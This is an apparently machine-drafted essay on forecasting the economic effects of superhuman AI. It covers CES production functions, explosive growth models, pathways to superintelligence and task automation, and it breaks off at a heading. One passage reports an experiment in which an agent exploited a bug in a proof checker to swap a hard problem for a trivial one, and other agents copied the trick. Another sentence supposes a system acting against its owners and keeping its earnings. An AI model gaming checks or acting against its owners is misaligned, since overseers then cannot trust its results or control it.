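# Economic predictions about superhuman AI when the route to it is uncertain

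## The forecasting problem and the economic terms it needs

Economists have long studied how machines affect production, wages and the division of income. The economics of superhuman AI concerns the extreme case, in which machines can do most or all of the paid work that people now do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do all the cognitive tasks that people can do. Superhuman AI clearly exceeds people, or large organisations of people, across nearly all of those tasks. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the relevant growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) prefer the term "transformative AI". They define it by its economic effect, as AI that makes machines so close a substitute for human labour that machines can drive growth on their own.

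Nobody knows which technique will produce superhuman AI, which work it will take over first, or how fast. A route is a particular combination of technique, order and speed. Comparing two routes shows why this uncertainty makes forecasting hard.

If AI companies automate their own research first, systems that can do the work of AI researchers will help to build better systems, while for a time little changes outside the laboratories. Hospitals and building firms will keep their staff, and the national accounts will look ordinary. Trammell and Korinek point out that people who expect this route also expect a nearly discontinuous change, with very little advance warning in conventional economic statistics. Ordinary statistics before the change therefore cannot refute their theory. This rules out the most obvious test of the theory, but does not make it false.

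Suppose instead that AI spreads slowly through ordinary jobs. A firm gives AI some of its bookkeeping and later its customer letters, and the workers it no longer needs look for other occupations. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of process from 2026 to 2030. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

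An official who must write a forecast today does not know which of these is under way, and a prediction about growth, wages or income shares may hold for only one of them. Trammell and Korinek derive a fall in workers' share of income towards zero for an economy in which machines can do the production, but they expect workers to keep a positive share if machines take over research alone. Even the prediction that growth will speed up has an exception. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, describes a model in which AI can slow growth or end it, because rapid machine-made inventions shrink the reward for the part of innovation that still needs people.

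### Output, capital and labour

Output is what an economy produces in a year. Capital is the stock of machines, buildings and other produced things used to make output. The labour share is the fraction of national income that pays for human work. If 100 workers with 100 machines make 100 units of output a year, and each worker earns two thirds of a unit, wages come to about 67 units and the labour share is two thirds. The owners of the machines receive the remaining third. Capital has historically earned roughly that share in developed countries, according to *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020).

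In the standard models the wage equals the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output that one more worker makes possible. Competition keeps it there, because if a firm pays less, a rival gains by offering more. The guide also assumes, for most purposes, that everyone has a job, but it adds that a collapse of wages in a model may in practice mean mass unemployment.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2, and firms spend a larger part of their budget on machines than before. If they use only 0.5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5 and the machines' part of the budget shrinks. Inputs are called gross substitutes when the elasticity is above one and gross complements when it is below one. Trammell and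 Korinek give factory-made and handmade goods as an example of substitutes. As factory goods became plentiful, people spent more of their income on them. Food is a complement to other goods, and people spent a larger part of their budgets on it when it was scarce than they do now. Left and right shoes are the limiting case of complements, with an elasticity of zero, because an extra left shoe is useless without a right one.

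A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Most of the work on AI and growth uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution, the CES form:

Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

Y is output, K capital, L labour and ε the elasticity of substitution. The weight a sets how much capital matters. A measures how effective technology makes machines, and B how effective it makes workers, so doubling B has the same effect on output as doubling the number of workers. When ε is exactly one, the formula simplifies to the Cobb–Douglas form, (AK)^a × (BL)^(1−a).

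In this formula, the small economy has a equal to one third and A and B both equal to one. Its machines then increase from 100 to 10,000, while the number of workers stays at 100.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Labour share | Wage per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (any elasticity) | 100 | 67% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 (gross complements) | 149 | 99.5% | 1.49 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 464 | 67% | 3.09 |
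| 2 (gross substitutes) | 1,600 | 17% | 2.67 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 3,400 | 2% | 0.67 |

The same hundredfold increase in machines raises output by half or multiplies it by 34. With gross complements the economy runs out of people to work the machines, and no quantity of further machines can push output above 150. The table also shows why the labour share and the wage need separate forecasts. At an elasticity of 2 the workers' share falls by three quarters while each worker's pay quadruples. Only with perfect substitutes does the wage fail to rise at all, and even there it does not fall. (It can fall once the model includes land, or lets firms move their equipment away from human workers.)

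Trammell and Korinek, relying on a 2022 review of estimates by Gechert and colleagues, put the current elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at one or below, which makes the two at least weakly gross complements. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman have argued that they are already gross substitutes. Trammell and Korinek reply that growth would then be accelerating and the labour share declining. This is a fair test, and the gross-substitutes view has not passed it so far. Much of the argument about AI concerns whether it will raise the elasticity above one.

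### Two regularities that AI might break

The test works because of two regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor identified in 1957. Over long periods, output per person in industrial economies grows at a roughly constant rate, and the labour share stays roughly constant. In countries at the technological frontier, output per person has grown about 2% a year.

Under the CES form, both can hold at once. With gross complements, adding machines can raise output only up to the ceiling in the table. That ceiling rises with B, technology that makes each worker more effective. If B grows by 2% a year and people save a steady fraction of their income, the stock of machines grows at the same rate as the effective workforce, output per person rises by 2% a year, and the shares of income going to machines and workers stay constant.

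Anyone who predicts a break from these regularities needs strong evidence. Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old, from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips. In the simplest model of automation, which Joseph Zeira published in 1998, each newly automated task should raise both the growth rate and capital's share. Neither rose much in the United States for most of the twentieth century, and any model of AI has to explain why before its predictions can be credible. Trammell and Korinek extended earlier tests to 2025 and report that growth was still not rising, and that any increase in capital's share was modest and had other plausible causes.

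On the other hand, two centuries is a short part of economic history. Growth clearly accelerated from near zero with the Industrial Revolution, and a forecaster in 1700 who extrapolated from the previous thousand years would not have predicted it.

### Three shapes of growth

Forecasts of a break propose different curves, but people often call all of them "exponential." Exponential growth has a constant rate, like a savings account at fixed interest. In double-exponential growth, the rate itself grows exponentially. Trammell and Korinek illustrate accelerating growth with a stock of robots that doubles in one year and triples in the next. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the level already reached, and the formula goes to infinity at a definite date.

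In the table, all three start with an output of 100 and a growth rate of 2% a year. In the double-exponential column, that rate itself grows by 2% a year, and in the hyperbolic column it is proportional to output. The growth rate at each date is in brackets.

| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (2%) | 100 (2%) | 100 (2%) |
| 10 | 122 (2%) | 125 (2.4%) | 125 (2.5%) |
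| 25 | 165 (2%) | 191 (3.3%) | 200 (4%) |
| 40 | 223 (2%) | 341 (4.5%) | 500 (10%) |
| 49 | 266 (2%) | 528 (5.3%) | 5,000 (100%) |
| 50 | 272 (2%) | 557 (5.4%) | infinite |
| 100 | 739 (2%) | about 59,500 (14.8%) | no value |

After ten years the two accelerating curves are almost the same, and the growth rate on the hyperbolic one has risen by half a percentage point. Nobody could tell from that decade of data whether the economy was on a path to infinite output in another forty years or was just growing well.

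Aghion and colleagues distinguish two types of explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date, as in the double-exponential column. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Their basic equation for a Type II explosion sets the rate of increase in technology A equal to A^(1+φ), where φ measures how strongly existing technology helps to produce more. If φ is positive, technology becomes infinite at date 1/(φA₀^φ), where A₀ is its starting level. If φ is zero, growth is exponential, and if φ is negative, the growth rate falls over time.

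Infinite output is physically impossible, as economists who write down such equations know. Their practical claim is that an economy might follow the curve for some time, until land, energy or something else limits growth. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) compares the infinities to those in theories of gravity, which mark where the theory stops applying. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't tell forecasters how far up the curve the economy will get, which is what they most want to know.

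### How economists came to the question

The idea of an intelligence explosion came from outside economics. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, usually dated to 1965 by later writers, Good (1966) reasoned that a machine able to surpass every human intellectual activity would also surpass people at designing machines. It would design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument is about intelligence and doesn't establish what would happen to output or wages. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff put a similar idea into equations. In his model, machines join the community of computer scientists, and computing power gets cheaper faster as that community grows.

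Robin Hanson applied standard economics to the problem. From 1994 he wrote about whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular scanned human brain that behaves as that brain would, and about how workers who could be copied would affect an economy. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which Sandberg dates to 1998, added machine workers to an ordinary growth model and found yearly growth of 45%, compared with 4.3% without them.

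When Sandberg wrote his survey, "singularity" had at least nine meanings, including accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict. He found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in the models' equations. He advised readers not to take the models too literally, because their main use is to make people state their assumptions. Trammell and Korinek later noted that most of these models don't specify how AI would fit into an economy.

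Mainstream growth economists began studying the subject in 2017. That September the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main network of American academic economists, held its first conference on the economics of AI in Toronto. Aghion and colleagues circulated their paper the same year. Eight years later the NBER held a conference at Stanford specifically on transformative AI. The *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, which opens the conference volume, treats human-level AI within a decade as a real possibility that economists should analyse.

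### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Forecasters still disagree despite having more models, and it helps to distinguish the kinds of ignorance they can face. An insurer with good mortality tables faces risk. It does not know which customers will die this year, but it knows the odds, and with enough customers the actual death rate will be close to the expected one.

Uncertainty about parameters is harder. Here the forecaster trusts the equation but does not know the numbers that go into it. In Sandberg's account of Solomonoff's model, the explosion arrives 4.6 years after machines reach near-human ability if spending on AI is 1 in the model's units, 11 years after if it is 0.1, and 21.5 years after if it is 0.01. Sometimes the parameters determine whether there is an explosion at all. In models where ideas get harder to find, automated research can set off explosive growth by itself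 only if the ratio of the gain from extra research effort to the growing difficulty of new ideas exceeds one. Trammell and Korinek collect estimates of that ratio. Two are too low for such an explosion. Bloom and colleagues found about 1/3 for the economy at large, and Ekerdt and Wu found about 3/5 after allowing for a decline in average ability as more people became researchers. The record of the semiconductor industry implies a ratio of about 5, easily high enough for an explosion, if that industry owed nothing to discoveries made elsewhere.

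More data might narrow that range but would do less to reduce uncertainty about which model is right. In some growth theories, research depends on experiments that people must run one after another, so additional researchers, human or artificial, soon stop helping. In others, faster invention makes each invention obsolete sooner, which removes the reason to pay for it. In either case, automated research may leave growth bounded whatever the ratio is. Past growth does not resolve this uncertainty, because Bloom and colleagues could estimate the ratio but not whether its two parts were both large or both tiny, and these cases have very different implications for a world with millions of artificial researchers.

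Taste also influences the choice of model. Sandberg complains that growth theorists tend to select equations that exclude explosions. He cites one paper that excludes any equation giving infinite knowledge in finite time or zero knowledge at some finite time in the past, which leaves only exponential growth. He is equally suspicious of people who already believe in a singularity and look for a curve that contains one.

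Deep uncertainty exists when people do not know, or cannot agree on, which model is right or how probable each candidate is. Forecasts of superhuman AI mostly face this problem. There are no earlier arrivals from which to estimate probabilities, and Trammell and Korinek decline to give any for the scenarios they review. If one model predicts growth of 2.5% a year and another predicts 30%, weighting them equally gives a forecast of about 16%, but neither model predicts that figure, and it depends on weights that nobody can justify.

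A robust prediction holds in every model, or on every route, within a stated set, so it does not depend on the weights given to them. The choice of set matters a great deal, because almost any claim becomes robust if the set leaves out enough routes. A robust policy performs acceptably across the set, and it can do so even where the predictions disagree. For example, a household can sensibly buy fire insurance without predicting whether the house will burn.

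## Distinguish the routes and translate them into economic quantities

A robust forecast has to start with a list of routes. The best-known list is in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses the term to mean roughly superhuman AI but also includes enhanced people. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a study group's summary of the book, lists his five paths as artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain–computer interfaces, and networks and organisations.

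The biological cognition route makes people themselves more intelligent. Bostrom estimates that choosing the best of a thousand embryos could raise a child's IQ by up to about 24 points, but the child would still take about twenty years to enter the labour market. A brain–computer interface connects a living brain to a machine. The networks and organisations route links people and computers so that the group thinks better than its members do.

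Of the five routes, Bostrom considers interfaces unlikely to produce superintelligence and thinks biological enhancement may produce a weak form of it, according to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*. Cleverer people and better networks could also speed up work on AI and emulation. He adds that having several paths makes it more likely that somebody reaches superintelligence by one of them. That is right as long as the paths don't share an obstacle, but some do. AI and emulation both run on computers, for instance, so a long chip shortage would delay both.

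### Four pathways beyond human-level AI

In *From AGI to ASI* (2026, since revised), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a more detailed account that covers only AI, describing four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence. They define AGI as a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than doing every cognitive task that people can do. By their definition, a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so perhaps ten times faster.

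Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. It is the only route with a historical record to extrapolate from. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Multiplied together, these factors give roughly tenfold annual growth in "effective compute".

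Money, chips and electricity may not keep up with that pace, and the supply of good human text may run out later this decade. AI companies can train on text from their own models, but doing this repeatedly without care can make the models worse. DeepMind's AlphaZero did reach superhuman chess by learning from games against itself, but chess suits this method because the rules always determine who won.

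The present method may also have a limit. Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind authors, proposes an "abstraction barrier", meaning that models trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones. The authors think a model trained only on what people knew before Newton is very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. The example is weak evidence for a barrier, since no scholar of that time could have done it either. The authors add that large groups of such models might get past the barrier even if it is real.

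In the collective pathway, many AI agents would together become superintelligent although none of them is much better than a person. An AI chief executive, for example, could in principle talk to every employee instead of depending on layers of managers as a human one does. But each extra agent needs its own share of chips and electricity, and a larger group takes more effort to coordinate. Human groups also gain a great deal from having different specialists, and nobody yet knows how much a thousand copies of one model can gain in the same way.

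An algorithmic paradigm shift would replace today's large pre-trained networks with a different architecture, way of learning or kind of hardware. This pathway is the hardest to forecast. A new method's advantages may appear only at large scale, so someone would have to fund large tests before knowing whether it works, using chips and software designed for the old method. New ideas may also become harder to find as the field matures.

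In recursive improvement, which I. J. Good described in the 1960s, AI does the research that produces better AI. The gains can come from better designs, better training data or a better division of labour among agents. Training runs, experiments and chip-making would still take time and money, and the gains may taper off after a few rounds.

Another friction is the need to measure whether each new system is better. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although other agents sent warnings and eventually organised a boycott. If an automated research programme relies on a faulty test, it may produce systems that are better only at passing the test.

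An accident, a public backlash or a new law could also lead to a deliberate slowdown on any of the four pathways.

The DeepMind paper pairs every friction with something that might overcome it and leaves the net effect open. One friction is that research is getting harder. Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up the pace of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. The paper's counterargument is that if AI could do a researcher's job, and effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. This calculation covers only the researchers' thinking, not their experiments.

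Genewein and colleagues stress that the pathways can run in parallel and reinforce one another. Cheaper computing makes it possible to run more agents, the agents can do AI research, and that research may produce a new paradigm. If scaling stalls, companies will probably look harder for a replacement. It would therefore be a mistake to assign the four pathways probabilities that add up to 100%, as if only one could happen.

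### Superintelligence as a set of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes superintelligence as comprehensive AI services, rather than as the single agent with its own goals that people often picture. In Drexler's account, companies develop many specialised systems, each of which performs a task that somebody wants done. A translation service might have superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology and still only translate. Some of the services develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover every task. In a talk, EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose here as "general" does in AGI. The collection also includes agents, which are some of the many products on offer.

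Drexler's argument for recursive improvement starts from the hypothesis that advances in AI allow step-by-step automation of all human tasks. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so these advances would allow step-by-step automation of AI research as well. The conclusion follows, but it depends entirely on the hypothesis.

Drexler also says that his argument doesn't depend on how fast, or in what order, AI takes over the various research tasks. This suits his purpose, because the argument holds despite many surprises about technology, but an economist needs to know the speed and order. Drexler's picture is consistent with AI taking over research in 2030 and nursing in 2032, and also with a gap of thirty years between them, yet the economy will look very different in the two cases.

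### What an economist needs to know about a technique

The owner of an accounting firm wants to know what an AI system can do, what it costs and how soon she can have it, not whether it is a transformer or a scanned brain. The technique affects the economy only through quantities like these, and six of them account for most of the effect.

**Cost.** A worker-equivalent is the amount of AI that does the work of one trained person in the same time. Its cost includes the chips, the electricity and any people who check the results. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At fourfold a year, a job that costs $1,600 with AI today would cost $100 in two years. Observed prices have fallen faster, partly because suppliers compete. One set of estimates puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, and another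 puts it at 13-fold.

However, these figures hold the system's ability constant. They show the falling price of work that AI can already do, but a human worker also does things that AI can't. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced systems may need much more computing power.

**Breadth and evenness.** In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues compared AI models with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with severe weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and staff checked, is the source for these scores. Both models are now old, but the unevenness matters more here than the averages, because a firm whose system handles 95% of invoices perfectly still needs a bookkeeper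 for the rest.

**Order of automation.** AI could take over research, office work and physical work in different orders. It has moved early into software and mathematics. For example, Genewein and colleagues describe a 500,000-line program that AI rewrote in another programming language in under two weeks. They make no forecast for robotics, which Sarma and colleagues list among the things that could delay economic change.

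**Speed of copying.** Training a human researcher takes years. A company with a working AI researcher could probably run twenty times as many copies within hours if it reassigned chips from other jobs, or within weeks if it had to install new ones.

**Chips and energy.** Each copy of an AI needs a computer to run on. A country with enough chips and power stations for a million worker-equivalents can run at most a million, however easy the software is to copy.

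**Ownership.** The technique does not determine who owns the systems and collects the income. A company could keep the same model to itself, sell access to it or let anyone download it. Sarma and colleagues cite work by Chessen and Chowdhury that treats concentration of ownership as a separate dimension of AI futures, which seems right.

All six can change at different times in the laboratory and in the economy. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes productivity or employment. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades later. ChatGPT, however, had 100 million users within two months. Neither case settles how long the gaps will be for superhuman AI, but a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts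 no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

### Four routes in economic terms

The table applies the six quantities to four routes. Drexler's services share a column with collectives, since a market in AI services is one way a collective could form. A paradigm shift has no column because nobody could say what values to put in it. The table instead includes whole brain emulation, the one very different technique that people have described in some detail.

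"Evidence" means that someone has observed it in present systems, though it may not continue. "Definition" means that it follows from what the route is, and the rest is guesswork.

| Quantity | Scaling | Many agents and services | Automated AI research | Whole brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a worker-equivalent | Falls at least fourfold a year for work AI can already do (evidence); unknown for a whole worker (guess) | Same fall for each agent (evidence); coordination adds to it (guess) | Falls faster than under scaling alone (guess) | Very high at first, then falls with the price of computing (guess) |
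| Breadth and evenness | Broad but uneven (evidence) | Many narrow services that together cover most tasks (guess) | Strongest in AI research, uneven elsewhere (guess) | Same as the scanned person (definition) |
| Order of automation | Software and mathematics early (evidence); physical work last (guess) | Whatever customers will pay most for (guess) | AI research first (definition); other work soon after (guess) | Research and office work together; physical work later (guess) |
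| Speed of copying | As fast as chips become available (evidence) | Same for each agent (evidence); large groups take longer to organise (guess) | As fast as chips become available (evidence) | Copies like other software (definition); each new scan is slow (guess) |
| Chips and energy | Large and growing needs (evidence) | Needs grow with the number of agents (evidence) | Experiments need a lot (evidence); better designs may save more (guess) | Unknown, probably large (guess) |
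| Ownership | The few firms that can afford the training (guess) | Many suppliers (guess) | The first laboratory to succeed (guess) | Whoever controls the scans (guess) |

Every entry in the ownership row is a guess, so any forecast of who will receive the income starts from an assumption. The emulation column contains no evidence because no human emulation exists. Most of the evidence is about scaling because that is what AI companies have been doing. This makes scaling the easiest route to model, but it is only weak evidence that scaling is the likeliest route to superhuman AI.

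### Why technique and economic route can come apart

Two very different techniques can give an economist the same numbers. Suppose one company trains a huge network on records of people at work, while another scans the brain of an experienced accountant and runs the emulation. Each system needs ten chips to do one accountant's work, at a dollar an hour per chip for hardware, electricity and cooling. Both companies can start a new copy in an hour, neither has robots, and both belong to their shareholders.

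With a million chips, either company can supply the work of 100,000 accountants for $1 million an hour. Human accountants paid $40 an hour would cost $4 million an hour for the same work. An economist predicting accountants' wages would use the same figures for both companies, although their engineering has almost nothing in common. The figures would differ if a court ruled that the emulation was a person and had to be paid a wage. Even then, the technique would affect the economy through cost and ownership, which are already on the list.

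Conversely, one technique can lead to two economic routes. Suppose a house costs $300,000 to build, excluding land. Half of that pays for design, planning, paperwork and management, and half for work on the site. If AI cuts the cost of the first half by 90%, from $150,000 to $15,000, the house costs $165,000.

If capable robots arrive two years later and cut the cost of the site work by 90% as well, the price falls to $30,000. If the AI is the same but the robots take twenty years, the price stays near $165,000 until they arrive. Even free design and management could not bring it below $150,000 in the meantime, because builders would still have to be paid for the site work. The equal split is made up, but any large share of physical work sets a similar minimum price.

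If robots arrive late, AI development would also slow, since people would have to build the chip factories and power stations. A very long delay may be unlikely, because AI that can do research could help design the robots. But factories would still have to make millions of them, and nobody knows how long that would take.

### Unlisted routes and mixtures

A list of routes includes only those somebody has thought of. Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* appeared a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Four years later, in a post revisiting the report, he wrote that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. His favorable assessment deserves some caution because he was judging his own work, but his admission about language models is more convincing.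 The case suggests that a forecaster can miss the technique completely and still be roughly right about how companies will develop and sell AI.

Mixtures of routes are harder to handle than the table implies. The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* predicts that work on brain emulation would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI before emulation itself succeeded. Neuromorphic AI borrows from the structure of the brain without copying a particular person. Such a system might have the high costs of the emulation column and the uneven abilities of the scaling column, so averaging the two columns would not describe the system or its effects. An economy could also start with scaling, move to automated research and end with a technique that isn't in the table.

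The six quantities also affect one another. If copying becomes very easy, companies will want to run more copies, which will raise the price of chips and therefore the cost of a worker-equivalent. A forecaster who fills in each row separately will miss these interactions.

Forecasters may find it helpful to start from economic quantities instead of techniques, because any future system, even one nobody has imagined, will have some cost, range of abilities and need for energy. They can then try out combinations, such as very cheap office work with no robots and a single owner, without deciding which technique would produce them. This covers many unlisted routes, but it still assumes that owners control their systems. If a system acted against its owners' wishes and kept what it earned, legal ownership would no longer show who received the income.

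## Predict growth when machines can do the production

Economists can say more about how an economy would grow once machines do all the work of production than about when machines will be able to do it. Trammell and Korinek, in the 2025 revision of their review, derive the consequences from a series of simple models. They assume at first that technology improves at a steady pace which AI does not alter. Any extra growth then comes from machines doing production work, including the production of more machines. (Automated research could change the pace of technology, but it is a separate mechanism.)

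### Machines that build machines

The simplest case is perfect substitution, in which machines can do anything that workers can:

Y = AK + BL

If output is measured in machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose people save a fraction s of output and turn it into machines, and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year. Once machines do most of the work, their number grows at a rate of sA − d. With 20% saving and 5% wear, the economy grows by 5% a year if A is 0.5, by 15% if A is 1 and by 35% if A is 2.

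This growth can continue even if technology does not improve. A shortage of workers no longer limits what extra machines can produce, so each one adds as much output as the one before.

The labour share is BL/(AK + BL), which falls towards zero as K grows. If A and B both equal one, an economy with 100 workers and 100 machines pays half its income to workers. At the same rates of saving and wear, it has 10,000 machines after about 25 years, and the labour share has fallen to 1%.

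If A rises as well, growth speeds up. Aghion and colleagues derive a growth rate equal to the rate of technical progress plus sA, before subtracting wear. If A starts at 1 and improves by 2% a year, the economy grows, after subtracting wear, by 17% a year at first and by 37% a year after 35 years, when A has doubled. Once machines no longer need workers, inventors also have a new reason to raise A, because the profit shifts from making scarce workers more effective to making machines that reproduce faster.

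People might respond to their growing wealth by saving less. Income would also move between people who live on wages and people who live on capital, and the first group currently saves a smaller share of its income. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about savers, these changes cannot stop the acceleration. Competition makes the interest rate equal to A, so as A rises, a dollar saved today buys more and more consumption later. People keep saving unless their interest in extra consumption fades fast enough as they get richer.

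Full automation could also arrive without any breakthrough in robotics. Suppose a firm can spend its money on ordinary equipment for its workers or on robots that replace them, and a robot that produces as much as one worker costs 10 units of capital. If equipment earns a third of income, robots become the better investment once the economy has more than 5 units of capital per worker. Ordinary growth raises capital per worker, so the economy eventually passes that point even if robots never improve. If robots cost twice as much, the threshold doubles, and an economy growing at 2% a year reaches it 35 years later. This makes full automation likely eventually, provided that machines that can do all work are possible at any price, but it gives no reason to expect it soon.

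### Close but imperfect substitutes

The labour share can vanish even if machines are imperfect substitutes for workers. An elasticity of substitution above one is enough to remove the ceiling on output. In the first section's small economy of 100 workers, with an elasticity of 2, increasing the number of machines from 10,000 to a million would raise output from 1,600 units to 115,600 and cut the labour share from 17% to 2%.

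Removing the ceiling does not guarantee fast growth, however. In that economy, output per machine falls from 0.16 units to 0.116, and it approaches one ninth of a unit as machines multiply. At that limit, if people save 20% of output, new machines amount to only 2.2% of the stock each year, while 5% wears out. The stock would shrink long before it reached a million. With A equal to 12 instead of 1, the same economy would eventually grow about 22% a year. Forecasters need to know both how easily machines replace people and how fast machines can produce more machines.

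### Why the last tasks matter so much

These formulas treat all labour as one input, but AI will probably take over some tasks before others. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, output requires many different tasks, and people must still do those that machines cannot. Machines replace workers perfectly within an automated task, but the tasks are gross complements, meaning that more of one is a poor substitute for another. If only people can serve food, a restaurant with unlimited automated cooking still needs people to serve it.

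Suppose that machines can do a fraction b of the tasks. If machines are plentiful, each automated task gets K/b machines and each remaining task gets L/(1 − b) workers. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, output is

Y = 1 / [b²/K + (1 − b)²/L]

With unlimited machines, the first term in the bracket disappears and output reaches a cap of L/(1 − b)². At 90% automation the cap is 100L, and at 95% it is 400L.

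The cap quadruples because the same workers now cover half as many tasks, which doubles the labour on each, and because only half as many tasks are left to limit output. At an elasticity of 0.3, the same step would raise the cap by a factor of about 2.7, still a large gain from automating 5% of the tasks.

The cap assumes unlimited machines, but a real economy would have a limited number. The table compares the two cases for an economy with 100 workers.

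| Share of tasks automated | Cap with unlimited machines | Output with 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 396 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 5,525 |
| 95% | 40,000 | 8,677 |
| 99% | 1,000,000 | 10,100 |
| 100% | none | 10,100 |

With 10,000 machines, raising the share of tasks automated from 90% to 95% increases output by 57%, but automating the last 1% adds nothing. By then machines are scarce, so workers and machines do the same kinds of work, and an extra worker adds exactly as much output as an extra machine. Automating the last tasks matters most when machines are abundant. Korinek and Suh, whose work Trammell and Korinek review, found that the economy can behave as if it were fully automated whenever automation outpaces the supply of machines.

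The model also explains how growth could stay steady through two centuries of automation. When tasks are complements, automating more of them has the same effect as making workers more effective, because workers are concentrated on fewer tasks. It also spreads the existing machines over more tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, if firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks every year, labour becomes 2% more effective each year.

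In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, the automated share of tasks approaches 100% while capital's share of income levels off at about a third. Machine-made output becomes so cheap that people spend little on it, and most income goes to the few tasks that still need workers. Economists call a similar pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that fast-improving industries such as farming tend to shrink as a share of the economy.

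This steady path requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. If existing machines also improve, growth or capital's share will generally change over time. The simulation therefore shows that steady growth is possible under rapid automation, not that it is likely.

A fixed list of tasks may also be misleading, since progress has created new work such as web development. Counting how many of today's tasks AI can do could make full automation look closer than it is. Trammell and Korinek reply that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, so a machine with all of them could do any new task a person could. Their argument is convincing for complete automation, but if a machine lacks even a few of these abilities, new tasks may keep appearing that it cannot do.

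### Adding land

Even an economy without workers would need land, minerals and energy. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor, which they call land for short, and assume that it keeps a constant share of income:

Y = A × F(K, L)^0.95 × land^0.05

F(K, L) is the combined input of machines and labour, and A now measures technology in general. The exponents give land a 5% share.

Once machines can replace workers, the combined input grows almost as fast as the stock of machines. In the long run that stock grows as fast as output, because people buy machines out of what they produce. If output grows at rate g, then g equals technology growth plus 0.95g, so technology growth equals 0.05g. With 1% technology growth, output grows by 20% a year. In general, long-run growth is technology growth divided by the fixed factor's share.

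The same reasoning gives a much lower figure for an economy in which labour is fixed and capital earns a third of income. In that economy g equals 1% plus a third of g, so g is 1.5%. Better technology raises output in both economies, and some of that output becomes new machines. Without automation, most of the benefit of the new machines soon disappears because there are no extra workers to use them.

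Land stops the growth rate from rising forever, but the labour share still falls to zero. Machine owners end up with 95% of income and landowners with 5%. The growth rate is very sensitive to land's share of income. If that share were 10% instead of 5%, growth would be 10% a year, and if it were 20%, growth would be 5%.

### Strict resource limits

Assuming that the fixed factor's share of income stays constant may overstate growth. If the factor is a gross complement to everything else, it eventually limits output however many machines there are, and its owners' share of income rises towards 100%. Output can then grow only as fast as technology increases what each unit of the factor can produce.

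Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and that share is not clearly rising. Humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the earth's surface. The rare-earth metals used in electronics exist in low concentrations throughout the earth's crust, so with enough energy people could extract more of them.

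The sunlight comparison is less reassuring at the growth rates these models predict. If energy use kept pace with output, growth of 2% a year would take about 430 years to use up a 5,000-fold margin, but growth of 20% would take only 47. The usable margin is also smaller, because nobody could collect all the sunlight. The comparison makes a few decades of fast growth plausible, but it is little evidence about growth after that.

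The low income share is also weaker evidence than it looks. Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that it may have stayed low only because people kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently. Estimates suggest that other inputs are poor substitutes for energy in the short run but better ones over longer periods. People would have much less time to make those substitutions if the economy doubled every four years.

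### The time it takes to build things

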